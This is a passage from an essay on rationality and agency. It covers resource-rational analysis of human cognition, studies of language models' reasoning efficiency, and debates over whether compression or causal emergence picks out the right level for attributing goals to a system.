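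The test could come out differently for conflicting desires. One could describe Anna as a committee of two, with a healthy eater in charge at lunch and a cake lover in charge at dinner. If tiredness merely disrupts her choices, the two members explain nothing that tiredness doesn't. But suppose Anna throws out the cake after lunch so that it won't be there at dinner, and in the evening she cycles to a bakery that closes late. Each member is then planning around the other, and an observer who treated them as two agents could predict that the healthy eater will start hiding the bicycle key.

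## Can a mind be rational in what it computes but not in how it computes it?

Anna's choices may seem to fit no single goal even if she is one agent with one goal, because she may have too little time to work out how best to reach it. Suppose she wants the best sandwich in a shop that sells forty kinds. She reads ten labels before she finds a sandwich she likes, then buys it without looking at the other thirty. Anyone who compares her choice with the full list will probably find a sandwich she would have liked better. But reading all the labels would have taken ten minutes, and the better sandwich might not have been worth the wait.

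In Marr's terms, the problem of finding the best sandwich belongs to the computational level and the habit of stopping early to the algorithmic level. Her method looks careless if the problem is only to find the best sandwich, but it may be excellent if the problem also includes the ten minutes.

### The right move, too late

In 1990 the psychologist John Anderson proposed rational analysis, a way to predict how people think while assuming very little about how the brain works. As he explains in *Is human cognition adaptive?*, the predictions come from the statistics of the environment and not from an assumed structure of the mind. The theorist states what a mental ability is for, models the environment it has adapted to, assumes as few computational limits as possible, and works out the best behaviour. If experiments contradict the result, the theorist revises the assumptions. Dennett's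 forecaster reasons in much the same way, but without an explicit model of the environment.

Memory was an early success for this approach. A name that someone used this morning is more likely to be useful again today than one they last used in March. An ideal memory would therefore make recent and frequently used items easy to retrieve, and would stop searching when the chance of finding something useful no longer justified the effort. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) reports that a model built on this idea correctly predicted how frequency, recency and the spacing of practice affect recall.

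Rational analysis works less well when the mind's limits matter a great deal. Computer scientists had already met this difficulty in chess. A program can in principle find the best move by searching every line of play to the end, but Russell and Subramanian point out in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) that this may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Although what the program computes is perfectly rational, it would lose every tournament game on time.

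One remedy is to choose the best amount and kind of thinking for each move. But making that choice also takes time, and it is often a harder problem than the original one. Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by comparing whole programs instead of moves or trains of thought. An agent is bounded-optimal if its program is

l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that machine M can run,

where V is the expected utility of running program l on machine M in the environments E. Eight megabytes of memory can hold about 2 to the power of 67 million different programs. Hardly any of them play legal chess, but under tournament rules at least one must have the best expected score on that computer. Some program therefore always meets the standard, even if nobody knows which.

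Russell and Subramanian work out the best program for some simple machines, such as one that reads postcodes on letters. If each second of delay reduces the reward by a fixed amount c, the machine should run the single reading procedure with the highest value of q − ct, where q is the procedure's expected reward and t its running time. Suppose a correctly sorted letter is worth 1. One procedure takes one second per letter and sorts 80 per cent correctly, while another takes ten seconds and sorts 95 per cent correctly. If c is 0.02, the fast procedure is worth 0.78 and the slow one 0.75, so the machine should run the fast one even though it missorts more letters. If c is 0.01, the slow procedure is better, because it is worth 0.85 and the fast one 0.79.

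### The best method a mind can run

Lieder and Griffiths apply the same standard to people. They call a method resource-rational if, among all those a given brain can carry out, it has the highest expected utility after subtracting the cost of computation:

h* = argmax { E[u(result)] − E[cost(t, ρ, λ)] }, over all methods h that the brain can run.

Here u(result) is the utility of the judgment or decision the method produces. The cost depends on the time t the method takes, the mental resources ρ it uses, and the value λ those resources would have had if the person had used them for something else.

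When Anna takes the first sandwich that is good enough, she is satisficing, a term the economist Herbert Simon introduced in the 1950s. Lieder and Griffiths cite a proof that satisficing is the best strategy for certain problems in which information takes time or effort to get, provided that the person adjusts what counts as good enough. Anna doesn't have to calculate this, which would take longer than reading the labels. Lieder and Griffiths suppose that evolution, childhood development and experience have usually found a good rule already, and that she only has to follow it.

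Marr thought that many different algorithms could solve a given problem. The choice narrows when we consider the resources each one uses, because the brain's speed and memory then help determine which is best. Simon had remarked that part of what we call the environment may lie "within the skin of the biological organism". On this view, a slow memory is a constraint to plan around, like any external one. A method that departs from the ideal answer can therefore be the best response to the whole situation, including the slow memory.

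The research method has five steps. A psychologist first describes a mental ability as a problem with an ideal solution, then proposes which basic operations the mind can use and how much time and effort each takes. From these assumptions, the psychologist derives the method that best balances accuracy against time and effort, and compares its predictions with people's answers and reaction times. If they don't match, the psychologist revises the description of the problem or the assumptions about the operations, and starts again. The revisions stop when the predictions are good enough or the assumptions are as realistic as the evidence allows. In the second case, people may still depart substantially from the best method, and the psychologist can then conclude that they are not resource-rational.

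### How many samples before acting?

Psychologists have asked people how long a cake will bake in total if it has already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median answer is close to the best prediction from real baking times, but individual answers vary widely, as though each person had thought of only one or two cakes. Some critics concluded that these people aren't reasoning statistically, since statisticians normally draw hundreds or thousands of samples. In *One and Done?*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) asked how much worse decisions become when a mind uses only a few samples.

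Suppose a player in a timed quiz chooses between two answers. Given everything the player knows, one of the answers is right with probability 0.7. The player can't read off that number, but can call examples to mind one at a time, and each example favours the likelier answer with probability 0.7. The player goes with the majority. If q is the probability that the majority favours the likelier answer, the player is right with probability

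0.7q + 0.3(1 − q).

With one example, q is 0.7 and the player is right 58 per cent of the time. With three, q rises to 0.784 and accuracy to about 61 per cent. Even a player who knew the probabilities perfectly would be right only 70 per cent of the time. Suppose answering takes one unit of time and calling up an example takes a tenth of a unit.

| Examples | Accuracy | Time per question | Right answers per unit of time | Score per unit of time if a wrong answer loses a point |
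|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 58% | 1.1 | 0.53 | 0.145 |
| 3 | 61% | 1.3 | 0.47 | 0.175 |
| 5 | 63% | 1.5 | 0.42 | 0.180 |
| 7 | 65% | 1.7 | 0.38 | 0.176 |

If wrong answers carry no penalty, the player should think of one example and move on. That player will sometimes give different answers to the same question, so anyone who tests single answers for coherence will find contradictions. But no other fixed number of examples yields more right answers by the end of the quiz.

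If a wrong answer loses a point, five examples are best. A probability of 0.7 is close to the value at which extra examples help most. The player doesn't know which probability applies, so Vul and colleagues average over all of them. They find that one example is then best whenever answering takes less than ten times as long as calling up an example, even if mistakes are penalised. This holds only if the player can spend the saved time on more questions, so hurrying would gain nothing in a quiz with ten questions and no time limit.

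People seem to take more care when more is at stake. Lieder and Griffiths cite experiments in which people at first chose each option about as often as it paid off, as someone relying on a single example would. As the payments rose, they moved towards always choosing the better option.

### Guesses that stay near their starting point

Someone who has to guess how long Mars takes to orbit the Sun may start from the Earth's 365 days and adjust upwards. People usually stop too soon in such cases (the answer is 687 days). Psychologists call this anchoring bias. Unlike the scatter in the cake estimates, it doesn't disappear when the guesses are averaged, because the same starting point pulls everyone's guess in the same direction.

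It can be sensible to stop thinking before reaching the best answer. Suppose a guess starts 320 days too low, each round of thought halves the error, and the guesser loses 0.1 points for each day of error. The first round saves 16 points, the second 8 and the third 4. If each round also deducts 5 points, the guesser should stop after two, with a guess that is still 80 days too low. If each round deducts 3 points, a third is worthwhile and the remaining error is 40 days. In the model that Lieder and Griffiths describe, the mind adjusts its guess by accepting or rejecting random proposals. With enough adjustments it would arrive at the best answer, but with fewer its guess stays biased toward the starting point. The model accounts for ten known features of anchoring.

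The resource-rational account of anchoring also predicts that the bias will grow when time costs more and shrink when errors cost more. *Empirical Evidence for Resource-Rational Anchoring and Adjustment* (Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues, 2017) tested this with an estimation task that varied the two costs separately and let people think for as long as they liked. In two experiments, people adjusted less from the starting number when time cost more and further when errors cost more, whether they had produced that number themselves or the experimenters had supplied it. The results count against the idea that anchoring is a fixed defect. They are weaker evidence that people stop adjusting at the best point, because almost any theory on which thinking takes effort predicts that people will think harder when they are paid to be accurate.

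### Planning, one click at a time

A 2018 study by Callaway, Lieder and colleagues came closer to measuring how good people's planning methods are. Participants planned a route past locations with hidden gains and losses. Clicking on a location revealed its value, so the clicks showed what each person considered and in what order. The researchers calculated which clicks a resource-rational planner would make and when it would stop. In the first experiment, this strategy predicted people's planning more accurately than earlier models. In the second, it predicted how people would change their approach when the pattern of rewards changed.

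According to Lieder and Griffiths, people achieved about 86 per cent of the best possible trade-off between the quality of their decisions and the time they spent, but their planning steps matched those of the best strategy only about 55 per cent of the time. An observer would rate them as rather good planners from their results but mediocre ones from their individual steps. Both figures can be right if many of the steps that differ from the best one are almost as useful.

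A larger study, *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning* (Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues, 2022), defined the best strategy as the one that maximises the expected utility of the finished plan minus a penalty for every mental operation used to make it. People's behaviour was broadly consistent with this strategy and didn't match any single rule of thumb. It also departed from the strategy in systematic ways, which the researchers think might come from mental limits that nobody has yet identified.

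### Can any behaviour be made to look resource-rational?

That last suggestion may be true, but it also shows how easily a theorist can explain away a failure. Any behaviour is resource-rational if the theorist assumes that every other method takes too much time or effort. Less extreme assumptions can also explain different behaviours. In the quiz, a theorist could account for a player who thinks of one example by assuming that mistakes carry no penalty, and for a player who thinks of five by assuming that each mistake loses a point. These assumptions add another unknown to the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann found between a person's goals and the way the person pursues them.

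Critics had raised similar objections to rational models before Lieder and Griffiths wrote. In 2011 Matt Jones and Bradley Love complained that many such models explained behaviour from the environment alone and ignored the mechanisms that produce it. A year later Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis argued that theorists had so much freedom in choosing goals and assumptions that their models were often "just-so stories". Resource-rational analysis answers the complaint about mechanisms by adding a penalty for using time and computation, but theorists must also choose how large that penalty is.

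Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs press this point in a commentary on Lieder and Griffiths. They argue that researchers appeal to limits on time in studies of decisions, on storage in studies of memory and on effort in studies of language, so the explanations may have little in common. They propose a single limit for every case, the amount of information a mental channel can carry. Lieder and Griffiths reply that minds have several kinds of limit, and that a shortage of time is different from a shortage of memory. They ask researchers to measure limits independently wherever possible and, when they have to estimate a limit from the behaviour they are explaining, to judge the model by how well it predicts other behaviour. They admit that the limits are still hard to measure, which makes their models hard to refute in practice.

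The critics Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus give examples of memory failures that seem to serve no purpose. Lieder and Griffiths answer that human memory may have adapted to finding one's way and dealing with other people, not to memorising ten-digit numbers. They may well be right, but they changed their assumption about the environment after seeing the result, so their answer deserves little weight until it yields a prediction.

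A study of gambling provides better evidence. People chose among several bets whose payoffs were hidden until they clicked on them. A computer searched for the best strategy for bets with low stakes and one outcome much more likely than the rest. It found a rule that psychologists hadn't described before, which is to look only at what each bet pays in the most likely case and take the first one that pays enough. In a follow-up experiment, people used this rule specifically for the kinds of decisions where it was the best strategy. The researchers had derived the rule from the theory before anyone looked for it in people, so they could not have chosen their assumptions about mental effort to fit that result.

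### Imperfect perception and the search for the best algorithm

People fall short of the optimum in many perceptual tasks, even though perception once seemed to be the clearest case of optimal thinking. In 2018 Dobromir Rahnev and Rachel Denison collected many examples and argued that researchers should concentrate on describing how people make these judgments instead of asking whether they are optimal. Lieder and Griffiths themselves report similar evidence. When people earn points for correctly judging whether more dots are moving left or right, they spend so long collecting evidence that they earn fewer points per second than they would by answering sooner. Other researchers have found that the measured noise in neurons is too small to explain how much people's judgments vary, which suggests that the brain relies on approximations that add errors of their own.

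In reply to their commentators, Lieder and Griffiths accept that people are not perfectly resource-rational and may be far from it in some situations. They describe optimality as a device for searching through the endless possible mechanisms of thought, not as a claim about what people are like. Rahnev, one of the commentators, agrees that the method can be useful even if people aren't resource-rational, and adds that its successes could never prove that they are. This position is reasonable, but more modest than the one Lieder sometimes takes. In a summary of his doctoral thesis, Lieder (2020) redefines human rationality as the best possible use of limited resources. Showing that people are rational in that sense would require evidence that the method can't supply.

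Another objection is that if finding a good answer takes so much computation, finding the best algorithm for finding answers looks hopeless. Six variables can be causally connected in more than three million ways, and ten objects can be divided into groups in more than 100,000. Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij argued in 2011 that exact statistical reasoning about such possibilities is intractable, meaning that the work grows too fast for any brain to do, and that good approximations are often intractable too.

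Lieder and Griffiths agree that nobody could do this while making a decision. They attribute the search to evolution and lifelong learning, and judge a method by its average result over the situations a person is likely to meet. By this standard, a resource-rational person will sometimes act on impulse and sometimes think for too long, so isolated examples of either don't refute the theory. This explains why people needn't solve the problem themselves, but it doesn't show that evolution or learning has solved it. Both are limited searches that can settle on a mediocre method, especially where a better one would make little difference to survival or reward. Lieder and Griffiths accept this, and expect people's methods to be only approximately resource-rational.

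### What problem is a language model solving?

Rational analysis requires a theorist to guess what evolution and learning have shaped a mind to do. For a language model, engineers have specified the main training objective of predicting the next word or piece of a word in a text. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should therefore start at Marr's computational level and ask what behaviour this objective would produce.

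Their main example is *Embers of Autoregression* (2024), by Thomas McCoy and colleagues. Autoregression means predicting each piece of a text from the pieces before it. McCoy and colleagues reasoned that a system trained to do this should do better when the right answer is common text, even in tasks where that shouldn't matter. They asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to count the letters in a list. It was right 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30 and 17 per cent when the answer was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. It decoded a simple cipher correctly 51 per cent of the time when the message was a likely sentence and 13 per cent when it was an unlikely string of words.

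Such a mistake could make sense for a system that predicts ordinary text from an unreliable count. Suppose the model's rough count makes 29 four times as likely as 30, but 30 appears ten times as often in ordinary text. Bayes' theorem then favours 30 by ten to four, so the system should answer 30, and it would be right in ten cases out of fourteen. In a test where both answers are equally common, the same policy produces errors on nearly every list of 29. The behaviour is erratic when described as counting but consistent when described as text prediction.

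GPT-4 is several generations old, so its scores provide little evidence about current models. The method still applies, but it is harder to use now that developers also train models to follow instructions and reach correct answers, which makes the combined objective less clear. The explanation also doesn't show that the model wants to predict text. Explaining a system by the training objective that shaped it belongs to Dennett's design stance, and the system may acquire other goals from that training, or none.

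Ku and colleagues also use departures from the ideal as clues to the algorithm. The probability that an event happens and the probability that it doesn't should add up to 1, and for any two events A and B,

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0.

GPT-4's probability judgments violated rules of probability systematically, in patterns much like those of people. When researchers repeatedly asked for the same probability, its answers varied most for events of middling probability, as people's do. A mind that estimates probabilities from a few samples would behave this way. If its estimate is the share of k samples that favour an event with probability p, the variance of that estimate is p(1 − p)/k, which is largest when p is one half. Other mechanisms could produce the same curve, but the pattern rules out an equal amount of random error at every probability.

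The amount of computation also affects how rational a model appears. When language models wrote out their reasoning before choosing among gambles, they almost always took the one with the highest expected value. When they answered immediately, their choices were noisy and they sometimes ignored the probabilities. Ku and colleagues compare this with psychologists' distinction between competence (what someone can do) and performance (what they do on a given occasion).

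### Do reasoning models spend their effort well?

When a model reasons at length before answering, researchers can read the reasoning to see which method it uses. Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, gave 3,000 puzzles to four models from DeepSeek and Qwen. Each puzzle had between 3 and 16 on–off variables, two of which determined an outcome by a known logical rule, and the model had to find the pair from a table of trials. It could test the pairs one by one, which requires little memory, or go through the trials and eliminate every pair that didn't fit, which requires keeping track of many pairs at once.

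The models mostly tested pairs when there were few variables and moved towards elimination as the number grew. Their choice of strategy also depended on the logical rule. With 16 variables there are 120 possible pairs. If the outcome occurs only when both variables in the pair are on, a trial with eight variables on that produces the outcome leaves 28 pairs. If the outcome occurs when exactly one of the two is on, the same trial leaves 64. Elimination is therefore less useful under the second rule, and the models used it less. The Qwen models hardly used it at all.

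Hu and colleagues conclude that resource rationality emerges by itself when models reason at length, because nobody had rewarded the models for saving computation. The experiment shows that the models adapt their methods to the problem in a sensible direction, but not that they choose the least demanding adequate method. The conclusion relies on assumptions about how demanding it is to keep track of many pairs, not on a comparison of how demanding each method would have been on the same puzzle. Puzzle size also explained only a modest part of the variation in method. Another model classified the methods, and it agreed with human labels in 86 of 100 test cases.

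A more direct test is to see how a model divides a limited budget. *R³-Bench* (2026) tested six leading models this way, giving each a single reasoning budget to share among several problems. Five did substantial work on more than half of the problems, but only one changed its strategy more than half the time in response to new evidence and the remaining budget. When the models worked without tools and the budget was moderately tight, three of the six would have scored higher if the budget had been split equally among the problems. Those three may well have reasoned sensibly within each problem, but they lost points through their choice of which problems to think about.

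## Does the best compression pick out one level of description?

A language model that works sensibly on each problem but divides its time badly among them looks competent at the level of the single problem and wasteful at the level of the whole set. To say what the model is trying to do, an observer needs a reason to prefer one of these descriptions. If compression can show that a pattern is real, perhaps the best compression can also show which level to use.

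Stated exactly, the proposal starts with a record of what the system did. At each level of description, the observer finds the model with the smallest

description length = bits needed to state the model + Σ log₂(1/p),

where p is the probability that the model gave to each event in the record. The observer then adopts the level with the lowest total. If the model at that level contains goals, the observer attributes those goals to the system, and otherwise attributes none.

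### A robot in a warehouse

Suppose a warehouse robot turns left or right at every junction. Its manager describes it as taking the shortest route to the loading bay. This goal takes 50 bits to state and predicts 90 per cent of the turns. An engineer describes the robot's sensors, its steering rule and a left wheel that sticks when the battery is low. This mechanism takes 600 bits to state and predicts 99 per cent of the turns. If the remaining errors follow no pattern, encoding each turn takes on average another 0.469 bits with the manager's description and 0.081 bits with the engineer's.

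| Description | 1,000 turns | 10,000 turns | Results of 100 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list | 1,000 bits | 10,000 bits | 100 bits |
| Goal | 519 bits | 4,740 bits | 79 bits |
| Mechanism | 681 bits | 1,408 bits | At least 600 bits |

The plain list is the shortest description for about the first 94 turns, the goal is the shortest from then until about turn 1,417, and the mechanism is the shortest after that. Nothing happens to the robot at turn 1,417, so it makes more sense to say that a longer record justifies a more detailed model. An observer who took the description lengths to show what the robot really is would have to say that it had a goal for a while and then lost it.

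The last column covers the same 10,000 turns, grouped into trips of 100, but records only whether each trip ended at the loading bay. The robot recovers from most of its wrong turns, so we can assume the goal predicts 95 per cent of these results. The goal then has the shortest description again. Even if the mechanism predicted every result, it would take about 1,900 trips for its better predictions to offset its extra 550 bits. The ranking therefore depends on what the observer wants to predict as well as on how much data there is.

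With enough data, the more accurate of two models always gives the better compression, however long the model itself is. A finer description can include everything in a coarser one and usually predicts better. So the proposal tends to favour describing a system by its goals when the record of its behaviour is short or lists only results, and by its mechanisms when the record is long and detailed.

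### Errors and computing time

Dennett thought the choice between a simple, noisy pattern like Jones's and a more accurate one like Brown's depends on how quickly the observer can spot the simple pattern, how dangerous mistakes are and how much effort the observer can spare, so he didn't propose that everyone should use the shortest description. In animals, many such choices are the result of evolution. In an example he takes from the philosopher William Wimsatt, an insect-eating bird tracks insects one at a time, while an anteater averages over an area full of ants. Scientists make the same kind of choice when they use Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's, or treat market traders as perfectly rational and informed.

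An error adds to the description length according to how improbable it was under the model, regardless of how much damage it causes. If one of the robot's occasional wrong turns could take it into a walkway full of people, the manager should want the engineer's model long before turn 1,417.

Description length also ignores computing time, which matters greatly for the chess player in the Game of Life. The starting grid and the rule already determine every move, so by description length alone the chess description adds nothing. But by Dennett's figures, working out a single move from the grid takes about 10¹⁸ cell updates, which would take a computer making a billion updates a second about 30 years. Dennett accepts that predictions from the physical stance trump those from the design stance, which in turn trump those from the intentional stance. But the better predictions require an amount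 of computation that he calls "usually unbearable".

One could add a penalty for computing time to the total, but the result depends on the rate. If each doubling of the number of steps adds one bit, 10¹⁸ updates add only about 60 bits. If each second adds one bit, they add a billion. The right rate depends on the forecaster's computer and deadline, not on anything about the chess player.

### Who pays for the planning?

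The manager's 50 bits specify where the robot is going, but predicting its turns also requires a map and a method for finding the shortest route. The 50 bits exclude both, on the assumption that the description language already includes them. If specifying them took another 1,000 bits, the goal-based description would be 1,519 bits long after 1,000 turns, and it would not be the shortest description however long the record was.

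Orseau and colleagues make a related point about their comparison of agents with devices. If the possible devices include every computer program, they include an interpreter that takes a goal as input, then works out and performs the best actions. Any agent can then be redescribed as a device by adding the interpreter, which has a fixed length. If that length is 1,000 bits, describing a system as an agent can never save more than about 1,000 bits compared with the best device, however long the record. A saving of that size would still be overwhelming evidence by their method, but it arises because the method counts the length of the planning program in a device's description and not in an agent's.

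Redescription also works in the other direction, since Shah's construction can describe any device as an agent. The new description is a few bits longer and gives the same predictions.

Changing the description language adds or removes at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translation between the two languages. If two models differ in accuracy, this fixed amount matters less as the record grows. But on a long record the more accurate model, which is usually the more detailed one, gives the shorter description. Descriptions in terms of goals therefore compare best with more detailed ones on short records, where the choice of language matters most. Millhouse suggests measuring how hard it is to translate a machine's physical states into a pattern, but that measure also depends on the language chosen for the translation.

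Orseau and colleagues mention that the observer's starting weights could reflect its background knowledge and limits on computation. This seems reasonable for a forecaster, but then two forecasters with different computers may disagree about whether the same robot is an agent without either making a mistake.

### Four choices behind every agent

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that this kind of disagreement is unavoidable. It starts from a common account on which an agent is separate from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its actions to that goal. To decide whether a system meets these four conditions, an observer has to make four choices, which the paper calls a reference frame.

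The observer must first decide where the system ends. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a stick, which can count as part of the person holding it or as part of the world that person is exploring. For a learning program that uses a neural network, the boundary could enclose the whole network or only its last few layers, and the best policy may differ between the two.

The observer must also choose the variables used to trace causes. A bird seems to be the source of its wingbeats, whereas a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball is not the source of its fall. But Kenton and colleagues, whose causal test Abel and colleagues cite, acknowledge that whether the test identifies an agent can depend on which variables are chosen.

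The third choice is what counts as a meaningful goal. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Ruling such goals out requires a further principle, such as Dennett's requirement that the attribution be useful.

Finally, the observer must decide which changes in behaviour count as adapting. A program that follows a fixed table adapts in the sense that it gives different outputs for different inputs, but not in the sense that its table changes.

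Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than their examples support. Speed also depends on a frame of reference. A passenger sitting still on a train may be moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the platform, but this doesn't make speed arbitrary, because a simple formula converts one figure into the other. Abel and colleagues have no such formula for agency, and they leave a mathematical definition of frames to later work. They also suggest that one might choose frames by their predictive power, but they don't develop the idea. That criterion would still leave much undecided, because the warehouse robot's manager and its engineer can agree on the boundary, the variables and the data and still rank the goal and the mechanism differently if they want to predict different things.

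### Is agency then only a matter of perspective?

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that Abel's view makes agency a property of the observer's perspective and not an objective feature of the system. They propose classifying systems by how they process information. Class I systems react to each input and have no memory. Class II systems have internal states that act as a memory but follow fixed rules. In Class III systems, the rules change as a result of what the system has done. Kagan and colleagues hold that a system must be in Class III to be an agent, but that being in Class III is not enough to make it one.

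This would exclude the thermostat without asking anyone what they find useful. But the classes also depend on how one describes the system. A program that adjusts its own settings after each mistake could be in Class II or Class III. If its rule is whatever the current settings make it do, the rule changes and the program is in Class III. If the settings count as part of its memory, the program follows one fixed rule for updating that memory and is in Class II. This is the choice about adapting that Abel and colleagues described. Kagan and colleagues put "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, although a bang-bang controller also works by switching fully on or off. They may mean thermostats that remember whether they are already on, but then the classification depends on a detail that many descriptions of a thermostat would omit.

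Their objection also overlooks a middle position. The manager chooses the record and the language, but how well the loading bay then predicts the robot's turns is an objective fact about the robot, and the manager could get it wrong. The manager can't leave out the record and the language and report simply that the robot is or isn't an agent.

### Which cheese does the mouse want?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard reach a conclusion close to Abel's by asking how finely to specify a goal. A mouse heading for a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just something to relieve its hunger. It may want to eat the cheese now or claim it for later. Similarly, a tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. If an observer states a goal as a list of conditions, someone else can always add another, and the behaviour so far may fit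 both lists.

Description length gives a provisional answer. Suppose that specifying a brand of cheese adds 10 bits to the description of a mouse's goal. As long as the mouse sees only one brand, the extra detail predicts nothing and the observer should leave it out. But if the mouse chooses between two brands and picks the same one 90 per cent of the time, encoding each choice takes 1 bit under the coarse goal and an average of 0.469 bits under the finer one, so the finer goal gives a shorter total description after 19 choices. An observer can therefore stop adding conditions when they no longer improve the predictions enough to offset their own length, but the stopping point depends on which choices the mouse has faced.

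Rajcic and Søgaard have other reasons for doubting that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. Current measures mostly assume a single agent in a world that doesn't react to it strategically. If two mice are competing for the cheese, one may walk away from it as a bluff, and the other has to guess whether its rival is bluffing or has a bad sense of smell. Each then reasons about the other's reasoning, and the calculations quickly become too large to carry out.

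They also doubt that looking inside a system will help. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. This is weak evidence that the weights contain no trace of the task, because running a network on examples of both tasks would presumably reveal which one it had learned. But the result does show that a goal may be hard to identify from a list of a system's parts even when it is obvious from the system's behaviour.

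Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score describes how well a formal model fits a system, and they accept that such scores can still be useful. The score can be objective once someone has specified the model. Their argument is strongest against the idea that such a score could reveal a goal without anyone choosing how to look for it.

### A hamster in eight chambers

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has proposed choosing levels by causal strength instead of compression. A compressed description can at best preserve everything in the detailed one, so by that standard the macro level can equal the micro level but not beat it. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, argues that the macro level can be the better account of causes. He calls this causal emergence and measures it with "effective information", which is how much we can learn from an intervention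 on a system about what the system does next. To calculate it, one puts the system into each of its possible states equally often.

His simplest case has eight states. Picture a hamster cage with seven connected chambers and an eighth that is sealed off. A hamster in the connected part is equally likely to be in any of the seven chambers a minute later, while a hamster in the sealed chamber stays there. If we put the hamster in each chamber equally often, it is also equally likely to end up in each of the eight. The effective information is the uncertainty about where it will be, minus the average uncertainty that remains once we know where it started:

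log₂ 8 − (7/8) × log₂ 7 ≈ 0.54 bits.

We can also describe the cage more coarsely, as a connected part and a sealed part. If we put the hamster in each part half the time, the part it starts in determines which part it will be in a minute later, so the effective information is 1 bit. The coarse description therefore scores higher, although it leaves out which of the seven chambers the hamster is in.

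Hoel compares choosing a macro description to choosing a code for a noisy line. A good code uses only signals that the receiver can still tell apart despite the noise, and a good macro description ignores distinctions that noise soon destroys.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, replies that the gain comes from comparing two different experiments. The hamster starts in the sealed chamber one time in eight in the detailed experiment, but half the time in the coarse one. If the odds of starting there are the same in both, the two descriptions score the same, 0.54 bits at one in eight and 1 bit at one half. Someone who knows the exact chamber can always work out which part of the cage the hamster is in, so they can never know less about what comes next than someone who knows only the part.

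Hoel had partly anticipated this objection, suggesting in his paper that nature may sometimes supply inputs spread evenly over the macro states. He later wrote in The Intrinsic Perspective's *a primer on causal emergence* that Aaronson's criticisms seemed to reflect a misunderstanding of the theory. But *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) accepts that overall effective information shows no gain when the interventions follow the observed frequencies, though it reports gains on many other measures.

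Aaronson seems right about the arithmetic. Still, an owner who can only choose between the two parts of the cage has a good reason to use the coarse experiment. The measure then shows how much control those choices give the owner. Someone with different choices might prefer another level.

Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, reads Hoel's result in much this way. Anyone who moves the hamster to the connected part also moves it to a particular chamber, so describing the cage coarsely adds no causal power. It does improve our ability to predict the results of our interventions. Dewhurst thinks Hoel has found a useful way to compare real patterns in Dennett's sense, but not a new kind of cause.

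The level with the most effective information may also misrepresent what happens at the micro level. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) points out that Hoel's original method didn't penalize a macro description for this, and that later versions require the macro states to predict the micro states to a set accuracy.

Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, no longer looks for a single best level. Eight states can be grouped in 4,140 ways, and the new theory follows a path through some of these groupings, from the finest description to a coarse one. It discards groupings that don't match the underlying behaviour and credits each remaining level with any gain in how reliably causes produce their effects and how specific those effects are. A computer's circuits, machine code and operating system could all contribute. *Engineering Emergence* (2025) likewise compares analysing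 only one scale to mistaking a flat slice for a solid object.

The new version still spreads its interventions evenly over the states at each level, so Aaronson's objection may apply to it too. Neither version tests for goals. The best description of the hamster cage shows which walls have doors, and it would be the same if a marble rolled around at random in place of the hamster.

### Levels that need no help from below

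One can also ask whether a level predicts itself, without asking whether it beats any other. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, call a macro level informationally closed if micro details add nothing to predictions about its future. If X is the micro description and Z the macro description, this means

I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z),

where I is the number of bits that one thing tells us about another. Their model is software. The result of adding two numbers in a program depends on the numbers, and normally not on which electrons happen to represent them.

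A standard model of a gas in two connected containers meets this condition. At each step, one molecule chosen at random moves to the other container. Suppose 30 of 40 molecules are on the left. The number on the left will fall to 29 with probability 3/4 and rise to 31 with probability 1/4. Knowing which container each molecule is in would not improve this prediction. Rosas and colleagues prove that a level that is closed in this sense is also causally closed, so anyone who wants to control the number of molecules on the left can ignore which ones they are. For real systems, this holds only if the micro description leaves out nothing relevant.

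Several levels can be closed at once, meaning that at each level the current state is enough to predict the next as well as anything could. Rosas and colleagues imagine a walker moving at random over a network whose points fall into two groups of 10 and three groups of 20. The walker usually stays within a group and occasionally moves to another. Predicting which group it will be in next requires knowing only its current group, and predicting whether it will be in a group of 10 or of 20 requires knowing only the size of its current group. The points, the groups and the group sizes are three nested levels, all of them closed, so there is no need to choose among them.

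Some closed levels are uninformative. The description "the gas is somewhere in the containers" predicts itself perfectly, and pure noise is also closed, because nothing at any level helps to predict it. Rosas and colleagues exclude such cases by working out the simplest machine that could produce the behaviour at each level. If that machine has only one state, there is no computation at that level.

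Few goals would pass this test exactly. The warehouse robot's battery is a lower-level detail that helps predict its turns, so the level of routes and destinations isn't closed. If no model at that level could beat the manager's, the engineer's model shows that lower-level details improve prediction by at least 0.39 bits per turn. People's goals have the same problem, since tiredness and blood sugar affect what they choose. A useful test for goals would have to let lower-level details improve prediction somewhat, and someone would have to decide how much. Closure isn't evidence of a goal either, because the gas has a closed level of description but no goal.

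### When do levels compete?

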